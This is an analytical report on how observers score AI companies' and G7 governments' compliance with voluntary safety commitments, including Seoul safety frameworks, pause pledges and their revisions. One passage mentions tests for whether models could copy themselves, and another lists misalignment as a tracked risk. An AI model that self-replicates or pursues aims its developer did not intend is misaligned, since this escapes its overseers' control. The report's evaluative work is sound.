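A reader can often narrow the range of possible scores by checking which promises the missing evidence concerns. The researchers found nothing from Apple on 14 indicators, but three of those belong to the promise on public reporting, which Apple breaks by not reporting. That leaves 11 unknowns. If the 12 insufficient answers also count as failures, the share of indicators Apple actually met lies between 13% and 50%. Of the 11, the most telling gap is on teaching the public about AI, because Apple could easily publish such work.

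### When a promise does not fit the company

The same commitments often apply to companies in very different businesses. The Munich signatories include Arm, which designs computer processors and has no social network to moderate. The Brennan Center marked Arm "not applicable" on four of the eight commitments and rated it on the rest.

The analysts used this mark when a company's products gave it no reasonable way to keep a promise, or when the company itself said that the promise did not apply. The second reason is risky because it lets a company choose which questions to answer. The first also needs care. For example, one of Arm's four exemptions is from transparency to the public, but a chip designer can tell the public what it has done about election fakes as easily as any other company.

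The Brennan Center also gave the mark to companies that had no chance to report. Warner's office never wrote to Zefr, and True Media closed in January 2025, while the Brennan Center was gathering answers to its email. These exemptions are fair, but a reader who sees the mark in a table cannot tell whether the company had no duty or was never sent a letter.

Wang and colleagues scored every company out of 30, so they could not leave out indicators that did not apply to a company. They usually gave the point instead. Eight of the 16 companies had no flagship model that produced sound or images, so each got all four points for watermarking and tracing such content. This raised the average for that commitment to 92%, the highest of any. The other eight companies averaged 84%, which is still higher than the average for any other commitment.

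Four free points for watermarking, out of 30 in total, raise a company's score by 13 percentage points. The effect is largest for Palantir, a data analysis company, which got another three for weight security because the researchers did not consider it a developer of frontier models. Its score in their results table is 47%, or 14 of 30. Without the seven free points it would have 7 of 23, or 30%. Elsewhere in the article the researchers give Palantir 37%, which matches its score with the free points for watermarking but not those for weight security.

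The same three points change the study's finding on weight security. In their abstract, Wang and colleagues report an average of 17%, with 11 of the 16 companies, including Palantir, at zero. Their results table gives Palantir 100% and puts the average at 23%. Scoring Palantir, which may have had nothing to secure, at zero accounts for the difference between the two averages. With either figure, the companies scored lower on weight security than on anything else.

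The default may have been too generous to Palantir and too harsh to Meta. The commitment concerns proprietary and unreleased weights, but anyone could download the weights of Meta's flagship model at the time, Llama 3.3. Arguably, most of the commitment no longer applied to that model, yet Meta got zero. Meta does have weights to protect before each release, so either a zero or a blank is defensible.

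The best remedy is for governments to write different promises for companies in different parts of the industry, as Wang and colleagues recommend, so that nobody has to decide afterwards which promises apply to each company.

### Partial credit

The Brennan Center rated a commitment as met when a company's claims covered the commitment's full breadth and included plenty of specific actions. It gave the middle rating for partial evidence or broad statements without enough detail. To judge breadth, the analysts compared each claim with the accord's example actions. They were stricter where the accord used firm wording, such as "by sharing best practices", and more lenient where it said "this might include".

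Google got both ratings for the same promise, to educate the public about deceptive AI content. In its update for the accord's website, it said only that it supported media literacy efforts, and the analysts rated the promise partly met. In its letter to Warner, it described information panels about elections on several services, support for a fund for fact-checkers and a contribution of €25 million, and the analysts rated the promise met. The letter may describe no more work than the update does, but an observer can check its claims by visiting the services to see whether the panels exist and asking the recipients whether the money arrived.

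Anyone checking the claim would first have to find out who received the €25 million. The Brennan Center writes in its main report that the money went to the fact-checking fund, but in its appendix that Google invested it in media literacy programmes and supported the fund separately. A vague claim would have avoided this contradiction because it would have lacked the details that conflict.

X wrote to Warner that its safety teams "remain alert to any attempt to manipulate the platform". The promise was about detecting AI-generated content, but X named no tool or procedure for doing so. Stability AI, which makes image generators, cited its membership in the Content Authenticity Initiative as evidence that it was working with the rest of the industry. Membership is easy to confirm but is weak evidence of effort.

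Partial credit lets a scorer record such answers without calling them a success or a failure. But a company that has done most of the work can get the same middle rating as one that has only written approvingly about it.

The analysts then combined the three reports by taking each company's best rating on each commitment. Inflection did not reply to Warner or send a website update, but it answered the December email. Its final ratings are one met, six partly met and one not met, and they do not reflect its earlier silence. The method credits a company's best answer even if it appears in only one place, and it gives more chances to companies that reply more often. It can also hide inconsistencies in the rating. In December, Google answered the question about public education by pointing to its website update. The analysts rated that reply "met", although they had rated the update itself only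 partly met. Google's letter to Warner would have given it the same final rating anyway.

Wang and colleagues used narrow yes-or-no questions with no middle rating. They reasoned that such questions leave less room for opinion, and that adding up the answers still gives partial credit. A company that does two of the three things in a commitment gets 67% for it.

The way the researchers split a commitment into indicators affects companies' scores. The fourth commitment, on outside reports of flaws, asks companies to set up bounties, contests or prizes for people who report weaknesses, "or to include AI systems in their existing bug bounty programs". Read literally, the commitment requires only one of these. The researchers made each a separate indicator, so Google, which had extended its existing programme, scored 50%, as did four other companies that had done only one of the two. The average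 for this commitment was 34%. If doing either had earned full marks, it would have been 50%.

A yes-or-no threshold can also produce odd results. The criterion for outside red-teaming requires a structured exercise whose organisers describe what the testers did. Stability AI earned the point by taking part in a well-documented public challenge in 2023. Salesforce had run two outside red-teaming exercises of its own but did not earn the point, because it had not published enough for the researchers to judge how structured the exercises were.

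### Agreement between scorers

Two of the four researchers independently scored all 480 pairs, giving a source and a quotation for every decision. They agreed on 363, or 75.6%. All four discussed the other 117 and settled on a single answer for each. As they worked, they wrote more specific criteria for each indicator. They attributed most of the disagreement to the ambiguous wording of the commitments and to differences in how much detail companies publish.

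The two scorers agreed 75.6% of the time, but they would have agreed about half the time if each had said yes at random to 53% of the indicators (0.53 × 0.53 + 0.47 × 0.47 ≈ 0.50). Their agreement was therefore roughly halfway between chance and perfect agreement. That is reasonable for promises as vague as "protecting children", but it limits the conclusions readers can draw from the ranking.

The 117 disputed answers come to about seven per company, and each is worth 3.3 percentage points. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft earned 25, 24, 23 and 22 points, so reversing a single decision could tie any two neighbors in that ranking. A different team might easily have ranked the four in another order. Scoring disagreements are much less likely to overturn OpenAI's lead of 70 percentage points over Apple.

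The companies' ranking also depends on how the scorer combines the indicators. Public reporting has seven indicators and outside reports of flaws only two, so public reporting counts for more than three times as much in a total out of 30. When the researchers weight the eight commitments equally, Microsoft (74%) overtakes Google (72%), and the overall average falls from 53% to 49%. The abstract of the conference version by Wang and colleagues gives a third average, 52%.

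The scorers published every score with its reason, which matters more than the exact total. Readers who think that some of Palantir's entries should be blank, or that one bounty programme is enough, can change those entries and recalculate, which they couldn't do if they had only a percentage.

### Disclosure, conduct and change

A well-documented score is good evidence of what a company has disclosed. One can reasonably conclude from the White House study that OpenAI had published far more about its commitments than Apple had by the end of 2024. But Apple signed in July 2024, 12 months after OpenAI, so it had much less time to publish anything.

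It is much harder to conclude that OpenAI behaved better. The Brennan Center's analysts accepted every claim as true without checking it independently, which is why they want the signatories of future accords to pay into a common fund for audits. Wang and colleagues also relied on company documents, and they credited companies for constructive steps even when other conduct conflicted with them. For example, Meta earned the point for protecting children through its partnerships with two child-safety organisations, although the researchers note that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

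The AI policy publication Transformer interviewed Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher who assesses AI companies' safety work, for *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House*, written a year after the first companies signed the commitments. He thought most companies were technically meeting most commitments, but often weakly. For example, Microsoft and Meta did not appear to test whether their models could copy themselves, a risk the commitments name. A Meta spokesperson replied that the company tested for autonomous hacking ability, which could be considered a precursor to self-copying.

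Transformer also cited a Washington Post report that OpenAI had rushed through its internal tests of GPT-4o in one week. According to a whistleblower, the company planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. The White House study gave OpenAI full marks for red-teaming. The researchers excluded press reports and scored each company on what it had published about its flagship model as of the end of 2024, which for OpenAI was o1, a later model than GPT-4o. The score and the Post's report can both be accurate, since they concern different models and rely on different sources.

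The two sources disagree about whether OpenAI's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for reporting flaws, covers problems with the company's models. Transformer reported in 2024 that it did not. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both points for bounties because, they said, it had extended the programme to cover model issues, and they cited the company's 2023 announcement. The terms may have changed between the two assessments, or one of them may be mistaken. An observer could find out by comparing dated copies of the programme's rules, and should do so before relying on either assessment.

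Scores based on companies' own reports are even weaker evidence of whether anything improved in the world. Matthew Mittelsteadt, a technology researcher at the Mercatus Center, searched the companies' letters to Warner for any number indicating how much their efforts were affecting the threat. He told CyberScoop, for its article *Tech giants reveal plans to combat AI-fueled election antics*, that he had not found one. The letters did contain figures, such as TikTok's statement that more than 37 million creators had flagged realistic AI-generated content, but that figure measures activity rather than results.

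The scores also lack a baseline, so some of the credit in both studies is for work that began years before the companies signed. Adobe's rating of "met" for developing technology against election fakes rests partly on the Content Authenticity Initiative, which it co-founded in 2019, five years before the Munich accord. Salesforce earned its point for protecting children by serving on a task force for which the researchers cite a 2019 source. The researchers' automated searches went back to the beginning of 2023, months before the first companies signed the White House commitments that July.

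Wang and colleagues found that the first seven companies to sign scored 69% on average, while the eight that joined two months later scored 45%. Both groups had more than 15 months to act, so the researchers suspect that the first group's business already fitted the commitments better. If so, the companies the White House recruited first had less to change than those that joined later.

The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work, did better still, averaging 74% against 41% for the other ten companies. Part of that gap comes from the scoring itself, because forum membership could earn points for sharing information. The rest may come from the forum's influence, or from large developers with safety teams being more likely to join.

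The Benton Institute, a US communications policy organisation, noted in its summary of Heikkilä's article, *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?*, that it was not clear what the commitments had changed. To find out, an observer would need to score each company twice with the same indicators, using archived documents from before it signed and current ones from after, and do the same for companies that never signed. Suppose the signatories' scores rose from 50% to 70% and the others' from 45% to 60%. The commitments could then plausibly account for about 5 of the signatories' 20 points of improvement, because the other companies improved by 15 points without promising anything. Even those 5 points might only reflect signatories writing up work they were already doing.

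## Checking the promise to publish a safety framework

In the Seoul commitments of May 2024, released by the UK government, companies promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the next AI summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. Observers have since collected dated copies of the frameworks and scored them several times, so they can ask whether a company published on time, what its framework commits it to, whether it followed the framework, and whether it has since weakened the text.

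### Published by the deadline

Nine days after the Paris summit opened, The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog non-profit, announced grades for the 16 original signatories in its Seoul Commitment Tracker. Ten of them had not publicly fulfilled every part of the commitment. Six received an F, and Anthropic received the best grade, a B-.

A company could fulfil every part of the commitment and still get a poor grade, because The Midas Project also judged quality in its tracker. It counted six companies as having done everything asked of them, but gave none of them better than a B-. It found vague risk thresholds at every company, including OpenAI and Microsoft. The ten companies it counted as falling short include Mistral AI, which had published no framework, and Meta, which had published one.

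METR, a research organisation that tests what AI models can do, keeps a simpler record of which companies have published a policy, without grading them. An early copy of METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists eleven companies and marks xAI's policy as a draft. The list does not include Nvidia, which according to MLex (2025) had joined the commitments only on 7 February, three days before the deadline, together with the US start-up Magic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and 01.AI. Nvidia had published its policy by March 2025, and that month's edition of METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies.

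The count has not risen since. Twenty companies have now signed. METR's December 2025 edition, still current in November 2026, lists the same twelve: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Six signatories have published no framework: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, and Zhipu AI, which now trades as Z.ai.

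The other two, IBM and Samsung, published different kinds of documents. According to METR, IBM summarised its existing governance practices, and Samsung released a safety framework for AI that runs on a device. The promise was for a framework about severe risks from frontier models, so Samsung's document doesn't fulfil it, though a count based on titles could include it. Counting IBM and Samsung, six of the original 16 signatories have no such framework. The number of F grades was also six, but The Midas Project's announcement doesn't name the companies that got them.

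Counting documents can also miss delays. METR's March 2025 count of twelve companies included xAI, whose document was still a draft. xAI published the final version in August, six months after the deadline. An observer who checked only in March, or only in September, would have recorded xAI as having a framework and not noticed the delay.

### What the frameworks bind companies to

The Seoul text says each framework should at least set out the thresholds at which the risk from a model would be intolerable, explain how the company chose them, and describe what it will do when a model reaches one. If safeguards cannot bring the risk back below the threshold, the company commits not to develop or deploy the model at all. The text adds that it "should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached".

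METR checked the twelve frameworks for such elements. All twelve describe safeguards for released models, some form of accountability and a way of updating the policy. Nine set capability thresholds, meaning levels of dangerous ability that trigger stronger safeguards; those from Cohere, Naver and Nvidia do not. Nine state conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development.

According to METR's lists, only six of the 20 signatories had all three elements: Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. This stricter count is slightly unfair to some of the others, because the Seoul text lets a company define its thresholds by something other than capability, such as an estimate of risk. It is also generous, because METR records whether an element is present and not how firmly the company has committed to it.

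Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, tried to measure that firmness. Working at SaferAI, a non-profit that specialises in risk management, they scored the same twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from established practice in industries such as aviation, nuclear power and banking.

Each criterion has a checklist. One checklist includes whether the company has defined, at least in words, the most risk it is willing to accept in each area, for example as a number of deaths from a biological weapon or an amount of economic damage from a cyberattack. The scorers then choose one of seven values: 0% if the framework never mentions the matter, 10% for a bare acknowledgement, 25% for partial treatment, 50% for a structured approach with important gaps, 75% for substantial detail, 90% for comprehensive detail, and 100% for an exemplary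 answer. They give less credit for "we may consider" than for "we will".

The researchers weighted the criteria by importance and combined them into four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them, and governance. Each group counts for a quarter of the total. Anthropic scored 26%, 21%, 41% and 49% on the four groups, for the highest overall score of 34%. OpenAI scored 33%, Google DeepMind 20%, and Cohere 8%, the lowest. The median was 18%.

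No company comes close to full marks, partly because of the benchmark, which Stelling and colleagues call aspirational because nuclear power and aviation had decades to develop their practices. To see what was achievable now, they combined the best score any company had earned on each criterion, using the same weights. A company that matched all of these scores would get 54%, three times the median.

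That imaginary company would score 75% on governance, against a median of 20%. Other industries have long had risk officers and board committees, and some AI companies have adopted them, so the rest could too. On risk analysis, the imaginary company would score only 39%, which suggests that nobody in the industry yet knows how to do this well.

The lowest scores often come from wording. Every company scored below 25% on defining acceptable risk in terms an outsider could check, because the frameworks use words like "severe" and "acceptable" without defining them. OpenAI's leaders make all final decisions, including whether to accept the risk that remains after safeguards. Meta's critical threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario, so a model that could help someone carry out an attack might stay below it if a rival's model could help just as much. Meta's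 framework also limits some security measures to what is "commercially practicable".

Stelling and colleagues conclude that the vagueness makes it hard to predict a company's decisions or tell whether it has kept its commitments. They concede that flexibility has a purpose, since nobody knows which safeguards will work on future models, and a company may treat its framework as a working document for its own staff. But the Seoul signatories agreed that others should be able to tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. A framework whose thresholds nobody outside the company can test falls short of that, even if it was published on time.

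The scores are also limited because the researchers recorded whether a company described a process, not how good the process was. A company could therefore score well for a threshold set too high to catch anything. The researchers also assumed that every company followed its framework. G42, an Abu Dhabi company that came third with 24%, earned 90% for promising annual external audits, but that promise is easier to make for a company whose models are further from the frontier. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, as the researchers disclose, so G42's scores are worth checking against the quotations they published.

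### Whether companies followed them

Checking whether a company followed its framework takes evidence from outside the framework, and public evidence usually covers only what the company promised to publish. In a fairly clear case, xAI committed in its framework to share its evaluation results, but it released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a model card, the document in which a developer describes a model's abilities, limits and test results.

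The dates of xAI's versions make the case more serious. The February 2025 draft included specific capability thresholds. Grok 4 exceeded them on tests of hacking ability, and in August xAI published its final framework without them. The company could fairly answer that a draft isn't binding. Still, an outsider who wanted to hold xAI to its draft thresholds had about a month to do so.

The dispute over Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is less clear-cut. Google released the model on 25 March 2025 without a model card, published a short card in mid-April and added more detail later that month. In August, 60 British parliamentarians signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, accusing the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. The critics argued that people had used one of the most capable models for weeks before they could read anything about its safety tests, and that the first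 card said too little about severe risks. Companies that signed the Seoul commitments had promised to report publicly on what their models can do and to explain how outsiders such as governments take part in assessing the risks.

Google replied that the March release was experimental and that it would publish the documentation when the model became generally available. It said it had tested the model for safety, that outside testers had also examined it, and that it was keeping its Seoul commitments.

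Signatories of the commitments promise to assess a model's risks "before deploying" it, with no exception for experimental releases, so calling the model experimental doesn't excuse Google from testing first. But Google says it did test, and the critics' evidence was about publication. Neither the promise to publish nor Google's 2023 White House promise to report publicly on each significant new model sets a date, so Google's slowness did not breach the literal text.

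That reading leaves the commitment with little value, since a safety report is most useful to people deciding whether to rely on a newly released model. A company could also avoid the duty to publish by choosing to label its own model "experimental". Google's own framework would not have resolved the matter. Stelling and colleagues gave a later version 25% for disclosure because it lists the abilities Google tracks but doesn't commit the company to publishing its risk assessments. A dated statement from an outside tester could settle the factual question of whether the tests came before the release.

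The word "deploy" causes a similar problem when companies use their own models internally. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on large-scale risks from technology, that external testing of its model was complete only after a period of broad internal use. If internal use counts as deployment, the testing finished late. The Seoul text defines frontier AI and home governments, but not deployment.

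### Comparing dated versions

A company can avoid breaking a promise by rewriting it first. An observer needs dated copies of every version to catch this. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, from the first in September 2023 to version 3.4. Five of them have appeared since February 2026.

She can then fill in the seven slots for the old and new texts and compare them, along with the event that triggers each action. Stelling and colleagues did this when xAI and Google DeepMind revised their frameworks during the study. The table also includes Anthropic's change, based on the Future of Life Institute reviewers' description of the new version.

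| Company and versions | Earlier version | Later version | What an observer can no longer check |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, February to August 2025 | External teams will test the safeguards | xAI "may" give vetted outside teams unredacted copies of its publications | Whether a promised outside test took place |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | xAI will notify law enforcement "immediately" | xAI "may notify" it | Whether xAI gave a warning it owed |
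| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | A threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, for example to twice the rate of 2020–2024 | The same threshold, measured against "historical rates" | Whether a measured speed-up crosses the line |
| Google DeepMind, 2.0 to 3.0 | Three named councils take part in governance | An "appropriate governance function" does | Which body to ask |
| Anthropic, 2.2 to 3.0 | Anthropic will not train or deploy a dangerous model without adequate safeguards | Anthropic will consider a pause, depending on its competitors | Whether it stopped when its own safeguards fell short |

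The comparison also has to record improvements. The Future of Life Institute credits Google DeepMind with adding manipulation, misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) and internal use to its framework. A company might also tighten its practices while simplifying the public text, so an outsider can show that the public promise became weaker but not that the company's practices did.

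Revising a framework is not in itself a breach, because the Seoul text allows companies' approaches to evolve. But companies must be open about the changes, "including their reasons, through public updates". Stelling and colleagues found no such justification for the changes at xAI and Google DeepMind. An unexplained weakening is therefore easier to call a breach than an explained one, whatever the merits of the new text.

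When Anthropic published version 3.0 of its safety policy in February 2026, it dropped its pledge to pause unilaterally. Semafor reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. Anthropic argued that if one developer stopped while others carried on with weaker safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace. It also argued that a single company could not meet some of the old policy's strictest requirements without the rest of the industry. In discussing the change, Stelling and colleagues cite a related argument that overly rigid commitments can distort risk assessment, because testers are under pressure not to find that a model has crossed a threshold if that finding would halt the whole company.

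The old pledge also had an exception. Version 2.2 already let Anthropic lower its required safeguards if a competitor without equivalent safeguards had reached the same point, on the reasoning that Anthropic would then add little to the total risk. If it used the exception, Anthropic would have to acknowledge the overall danger from AI systems and press the US government to act. Anyone who read only the headline promise in version 2.2 would have overestimated how much version 3.0 took away.

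The revision still removed an important requirement, that Anthropic stop by default unless it had a reason to continue. The new text lets the company continue if a competitor is close behind, which is nearly always the case in a race. One of the Future of Life Institute's reviewers judged that the retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", since Anthropic's framework had been the model for others.

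The disagreement is about what a lone pause would achieve. If rivals would take over the lead, Anthropic's argument is strong, and keeping a pledge it never expected to honour would have been worse than dropping it. If a leading company's pause would pressure rivals and governments to follow, the pledge was valuable because it did not depend on anyone else. No leading company had halted development alone under such a pledge, so neither side can point to evidence.

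Whether version 3.0 fits the Seoul commitments is also debatable. The promise not to develop or deploy a model when safeguards fall short has no exception for competition. Anthropic could argue that its approach has evolved and that it has published its reasons, as the text allows. A critic could reply that the text lets companies change only how they keep the promise.

METR's comparison and SaferAI's ratings both cover version 2.2, so their favourable findings on Anthropic's halting conditions apply to a policy the company has since replaced.

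### The Summer 2026 index

The Future of Life Institute found the same movement at other companies. Its *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July, assesses nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas, from tests for dangerous abilities to the treatment of whistleblowers. The institute's staff collected public documents, press reports and benchmark results up to 3 June 2026 and sent the companies a 35-question survey, which Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai answered.

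Seven outside experts then graded the companies, each in the areas they knew best. The institute told them what each grade should mean but gave them no fixed weights for the indicators. It averaged the experts' grades within each area, then averaged the six area grades.

| Company | Overall grade | Score (A+ is 4.3) | Grade for safety frameworks | Published a framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | B- | Yes |
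| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | C- | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | D- | No |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | D- | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D | Yes |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | No |

The letter grades exaggerate some differences. A C+ starts at 2.3, so OpenAI missed it by 0.02, and the index lists the company's grade as a C in the table but a C+ in the text. xAI was 0.05 short of a D-. OpenAI's drop from a C+ in the previous edition (winter 2025) could also be partly due to changes in the index, which added two indicators, on safety incidents and military use, and one panel member.

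The reviewers found that Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI had all weakened or voided their pledges to pause. They found that OpenAI's revised framework lets it adjust its requirements according to what competitors do, that Google DeepMind had in effect voided the pause commitments in its earlier versions, and that Meta had also backtracked. In December 2025, METR had listed all four companies as having conditions for halting deployment and development. Both findings can be right, since METR would count a heavily qualified condition as present, and Anthropic changed its policy after METR compiled the list.

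The reviewers worry that each company's exception depends on what the others do. If four companies each promise to be strict unless a rival is lax, one lax rival releases all four from their promises, and each company that relaxes its standards gives the others another reason to relax theirs.

Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute behind the index has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, and that several of the index's reviewers share that concern. Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the approach penalises companies that release their models' weights, because their customers choose the safety controls. These are good reasons to treat the overall grades as the judgement of a particular group of experts. They matter much less to the finding about pause pledges, which anyone can check by reading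 the old and new frameworks.

Reviewers also differed in how much credit they gave companies for signing commitments. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud have no framework, but reviewers raised their grades slightly for signing safety commitments and having dedicated safety teams. One reviewer dismissed such commitments as generic. Mistral signed the Seoul commitments but published no framework, and got an F.

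### Why one company gets three different scores

OpenAI received 83% in Wang and colleagues' study of the White House commitments, 33% from SaferAI and a C from the Future of Life Institute. All three grades can be accurate, because each assessment measured something different and used a different standard for full marks.

| | Wang and colleagues | Stelling and colleagues | Future of Life Institute |
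|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | What each company had published by the end of 2024 | The text of the safety framework and nothing else | Public evidence, press reports and survey answers up to June 2026 |
| Full marks mean | The company has shown that it did what it promised in 2023 | The framework matches the best practice of high-risk industries | The company meets an expert panel's absolute standard |
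| Method | 30 yes-or-no indicators | 65 weighted criteria, seven possible values each | Letter grades, averaged |
| OpenAI | 83% | 33% | C |
| Anthropic | 80% | 34% | C+ |
| Google | 77% | 20% | C |

The same company can score well or badly on outside testing, depending on the assessment. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI full marks for red-teaming, but Stelling and colleagues gave it only 50% for external review. OpenAI's framework requires outsiders to check its security controls and stress-test its safeguards, but does not require anyone to audit whether the company follows the framework. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers called OpenAI's external testing strong and its range of risk tests the broadest, but they also weighed the late timing and OpenAI's offer to pay testers, and gave it a C+ for risk assessment.

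A safety framework's grade can depend more on the standard than on the evidence. The Future of Life Institute used SaferAI's indicators and drew on its evidence, but had its own panel grade the frameworks. The panel gave OpenAI a C+, which is 2.3 out of a possible 4.3, or about 53%. SaferAI had given OpenAI's framework 33%. OpenAI may have revised some of the text between the two assessments, but most of the gap probably arises because SaferAI compared the company with nuclear power stations, while the panel used its own idea of good, middling and poor.

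The three assessments agree much more on how companies rank than on their scores. All three put OpenAI and Anthropic in the top two places, in either order. Further down, the ranking depends on what the scorer counts. SaferAI gave Meta 21% and Google DeepMind 20%, because Meta's framework describes threat scenarios more explicitly and Google's relies more on words like "may". AI Lab Watch, a project by Zach Stein-Perlman that also looks at companies' wider safety work, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

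The scores also go out of date. If OpenAI quoted its 83% in late 2026, that score would be based on disclosures about two years old, which can't be used to assess its current framework.

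## Judging governments on their summit declarations

Governments rarely publish anything like a company's safety framework, so an observer has no single document to score. The evidence of what they did after a summit is spread across budgets, laws, speeches and agency websites, and often nobody is responsible for collecting it. The G7 Research Group, a network of scholars, students and professionals run from the University of Toronto, collects it for the G7, the yearly summit of Canada, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, the United Kingdom, the United States and the EU. Its volunteers have scored the members every year since 1996.

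Leaders quote the results. The *2024 G7 Apulia Summit Final Compliance Report* (Rudolph and MacKellar, 2025) reprints a 2015 remark by Angela Merkel, then German chancellor, that according to the university the G7 had achieved about 80% of its goals and Germany 87%. A score quoted this way becomes a progress claim, and readers can judge it only if they know how the analysts arrived at it.

### From communiqué to percentage

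Analysts first split the leaders' communiqué into separate commitments. The Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (2026) requires a commitment to be discrete, precise, politically binding, future-oriented and collectively agreed by the leaders. Whether a clause qualifies depends largely on its verb. "Pledge", "agree" and "will" normally count, "welcome" and "recognize the importance" do not, and "promote" and "support" depend on the context. Several clauses of the November 2026 Paris Declaration would not count as commitments under these rules.

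In practice the group counts vague sentences as commitments. *G7 AI Governance* (Kirton, 2025) lists the AI commitments from the 2025 summit at Kananaskis, Canada, including "We will power AI now and into the future," which seems hard for any government to break.

Next, the group chooses which commitments to score, since it doesn't have enough analysts for all of them. In 2025 it chose 20 of 148. It first looks for important commitments, a balance of subjects and at least one commitment from each document the leaders issued. It then considers whether a member could comply within a year and whether reliable information is available.

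An analyst writes an interpretation of each chosen commitment before anyone scores it. In 2024, for example, the leaders promised to work towards AI that supports inclusiveness and "equal opportunities in the world of work". Rudolph and MacKellar's team defined the main words, mostly from dictionaries, and then set thresholds:

| Score | What a member had to do on AI and work |
|---|---|
| +1 (full compliance) | Take at least four strong actions, such as funding research on how AI will change jobs, or setting up retraining programmes |
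| 0 (partial compliance) | Take one to three strong actions, or several weak ones, such as attending meetings or voicing support |
| −1 (non-compliance) | Take no strong action and fewer than four weak ones, act against the promise, or promote AI at work without doing anything for inclusiveness |

The analysts then search public sources for what each member did between one summit and the next. If they find nothing after trying every source they can, they list those sources and give the member −1. The Brennan Center applied the same harsh rule to companies' silence, but it does less damage here because governments publish much more about their programmes than companies do.

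The group publishes an interim score about halfway between summits and a final one shortly before the next. It invites anyone to send missing evidence and may change a score as a result. It keeps comments anonymous, so a reader can't tell whether a government's score rose because of evidence the government itself supplied.

The last step is to average the scores and convert the average to a percentage by adding 1, dividing by 2 and multiplying by 100. On AI and work, seven members scored +1 and France scored 0, so the average was 7 ÷ 8 = 0.875, or 94%. Partial compliance converts to 50%, and a government could have got that score just by attending meetings and voicing support often enough.

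### The scores for AI promises

The latest results, from June 2026, are in *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026), which gives an average compliance score of 80% across 20 selected commitments. The EU scored highest at 95%, followed by Canada at 93%, and Japan scored lowest at 65%. Two of the 20 commitments were about AI, and members averaged 88% on each.

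Adding those two to the earlier results gives seven scored promises on AI since 2018, when G7 leaders first made any:

| Summit | Promise | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Charlevoix, 2018 | Promote workforce development and reskilling | 75% |
| Biarritz, 2019 | Explore ways to share research results and best practices on AI | 100% |
| Cornwall, 2021 | "Aim to rally" partners around an open, human-centred approach to AI | 94% |
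| Hiroshima, 2023 | Have ministers set up a process for discussing generative AI by the end of the year | 100% |
| Apulia, 2024 | Work to ensure that AI fosters inclusiveness and equal opportunities at work | 94% |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | Sustain investment in programmes that help smaller firms adopt AI | 88% |
| Kananaskis, 2025 | Adopt AI to help build secure and affordable energy systems | 88% |

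Compliance with the seven promises averages about 91%. Kirton, who directs the group, included only the first four in his table. They averaged 92%, compared with 78% for G7 promises on all subjects since the summits began. He concluded that governments do what their leaders promise together.

That conclusion rests on little evidence. By Kirton's count, and leaving out those on quantum technology, G7 leaders made about 105 commitments on AI between 2018 and 2025. Analysts have scored seven of them, roughly one in fifteen, and none of the seven is about making AI safer. In 2018 the leaders also promised to foster initiatives on safety and transparency and to provide guidance on human intervention in decisions made by AI. In 2024 they promised closer coordination between their national AI institutes, to work towards a shared understanding of risk management. Kirton's list gives no score for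 any of these promises. A minister could cite a respectable source for saying that the G7 keeps nine in ten of its promises on AI, but the public would learn almost nothing about safety from that claim.

Some of the published figures also need checking. In *G7 France*, a book for the 2026 summit, Scott reports an average of 74% for 22 promises on digital subjects, including AI, with a lowest yearly score of 72% and scores above 90% for 2000, 2023 and 2024. Those yearly scores should produce an average above 75%. The Kananaskis report lists border management at 94% in the written summary and 100% in the tables. The scores for each member are the safest place to start, because anyone can add them up again.

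### What the scores leave out

The choice of which commitments to score can shift the result in either direction. The group prefers promises that members can keep within a year and that leave a public record, which probably raises the average, because slow or secret work is harder to show. The choice can also miss a summit's main subject. Kirton counts 21 of the 24 AI commitments at Charlevoix as dealing with risks, but the only one scored is about retraining workers. An observer with limited time could instead number all the commitments and draw 20 at random. The sample would leave out some important ones, but its average would be a fair estimate for the whole communiqué.

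The choice of commitments also makes it risky to compare years. The *2023 G7 Hiroshima Summit Final Compliance Report* (Hazra and Bisagni, 2024) found average compliance of 96%, with full marks for every member on 12 of the 20 commitments. The average fell to 92% for the 2024 summit and 80% for 2025. Governments may have become worse at keeping promises, or the analysts may have picked harder ones. Comparing members within one year is safer, since all of them are judged on the same 20 commitments.

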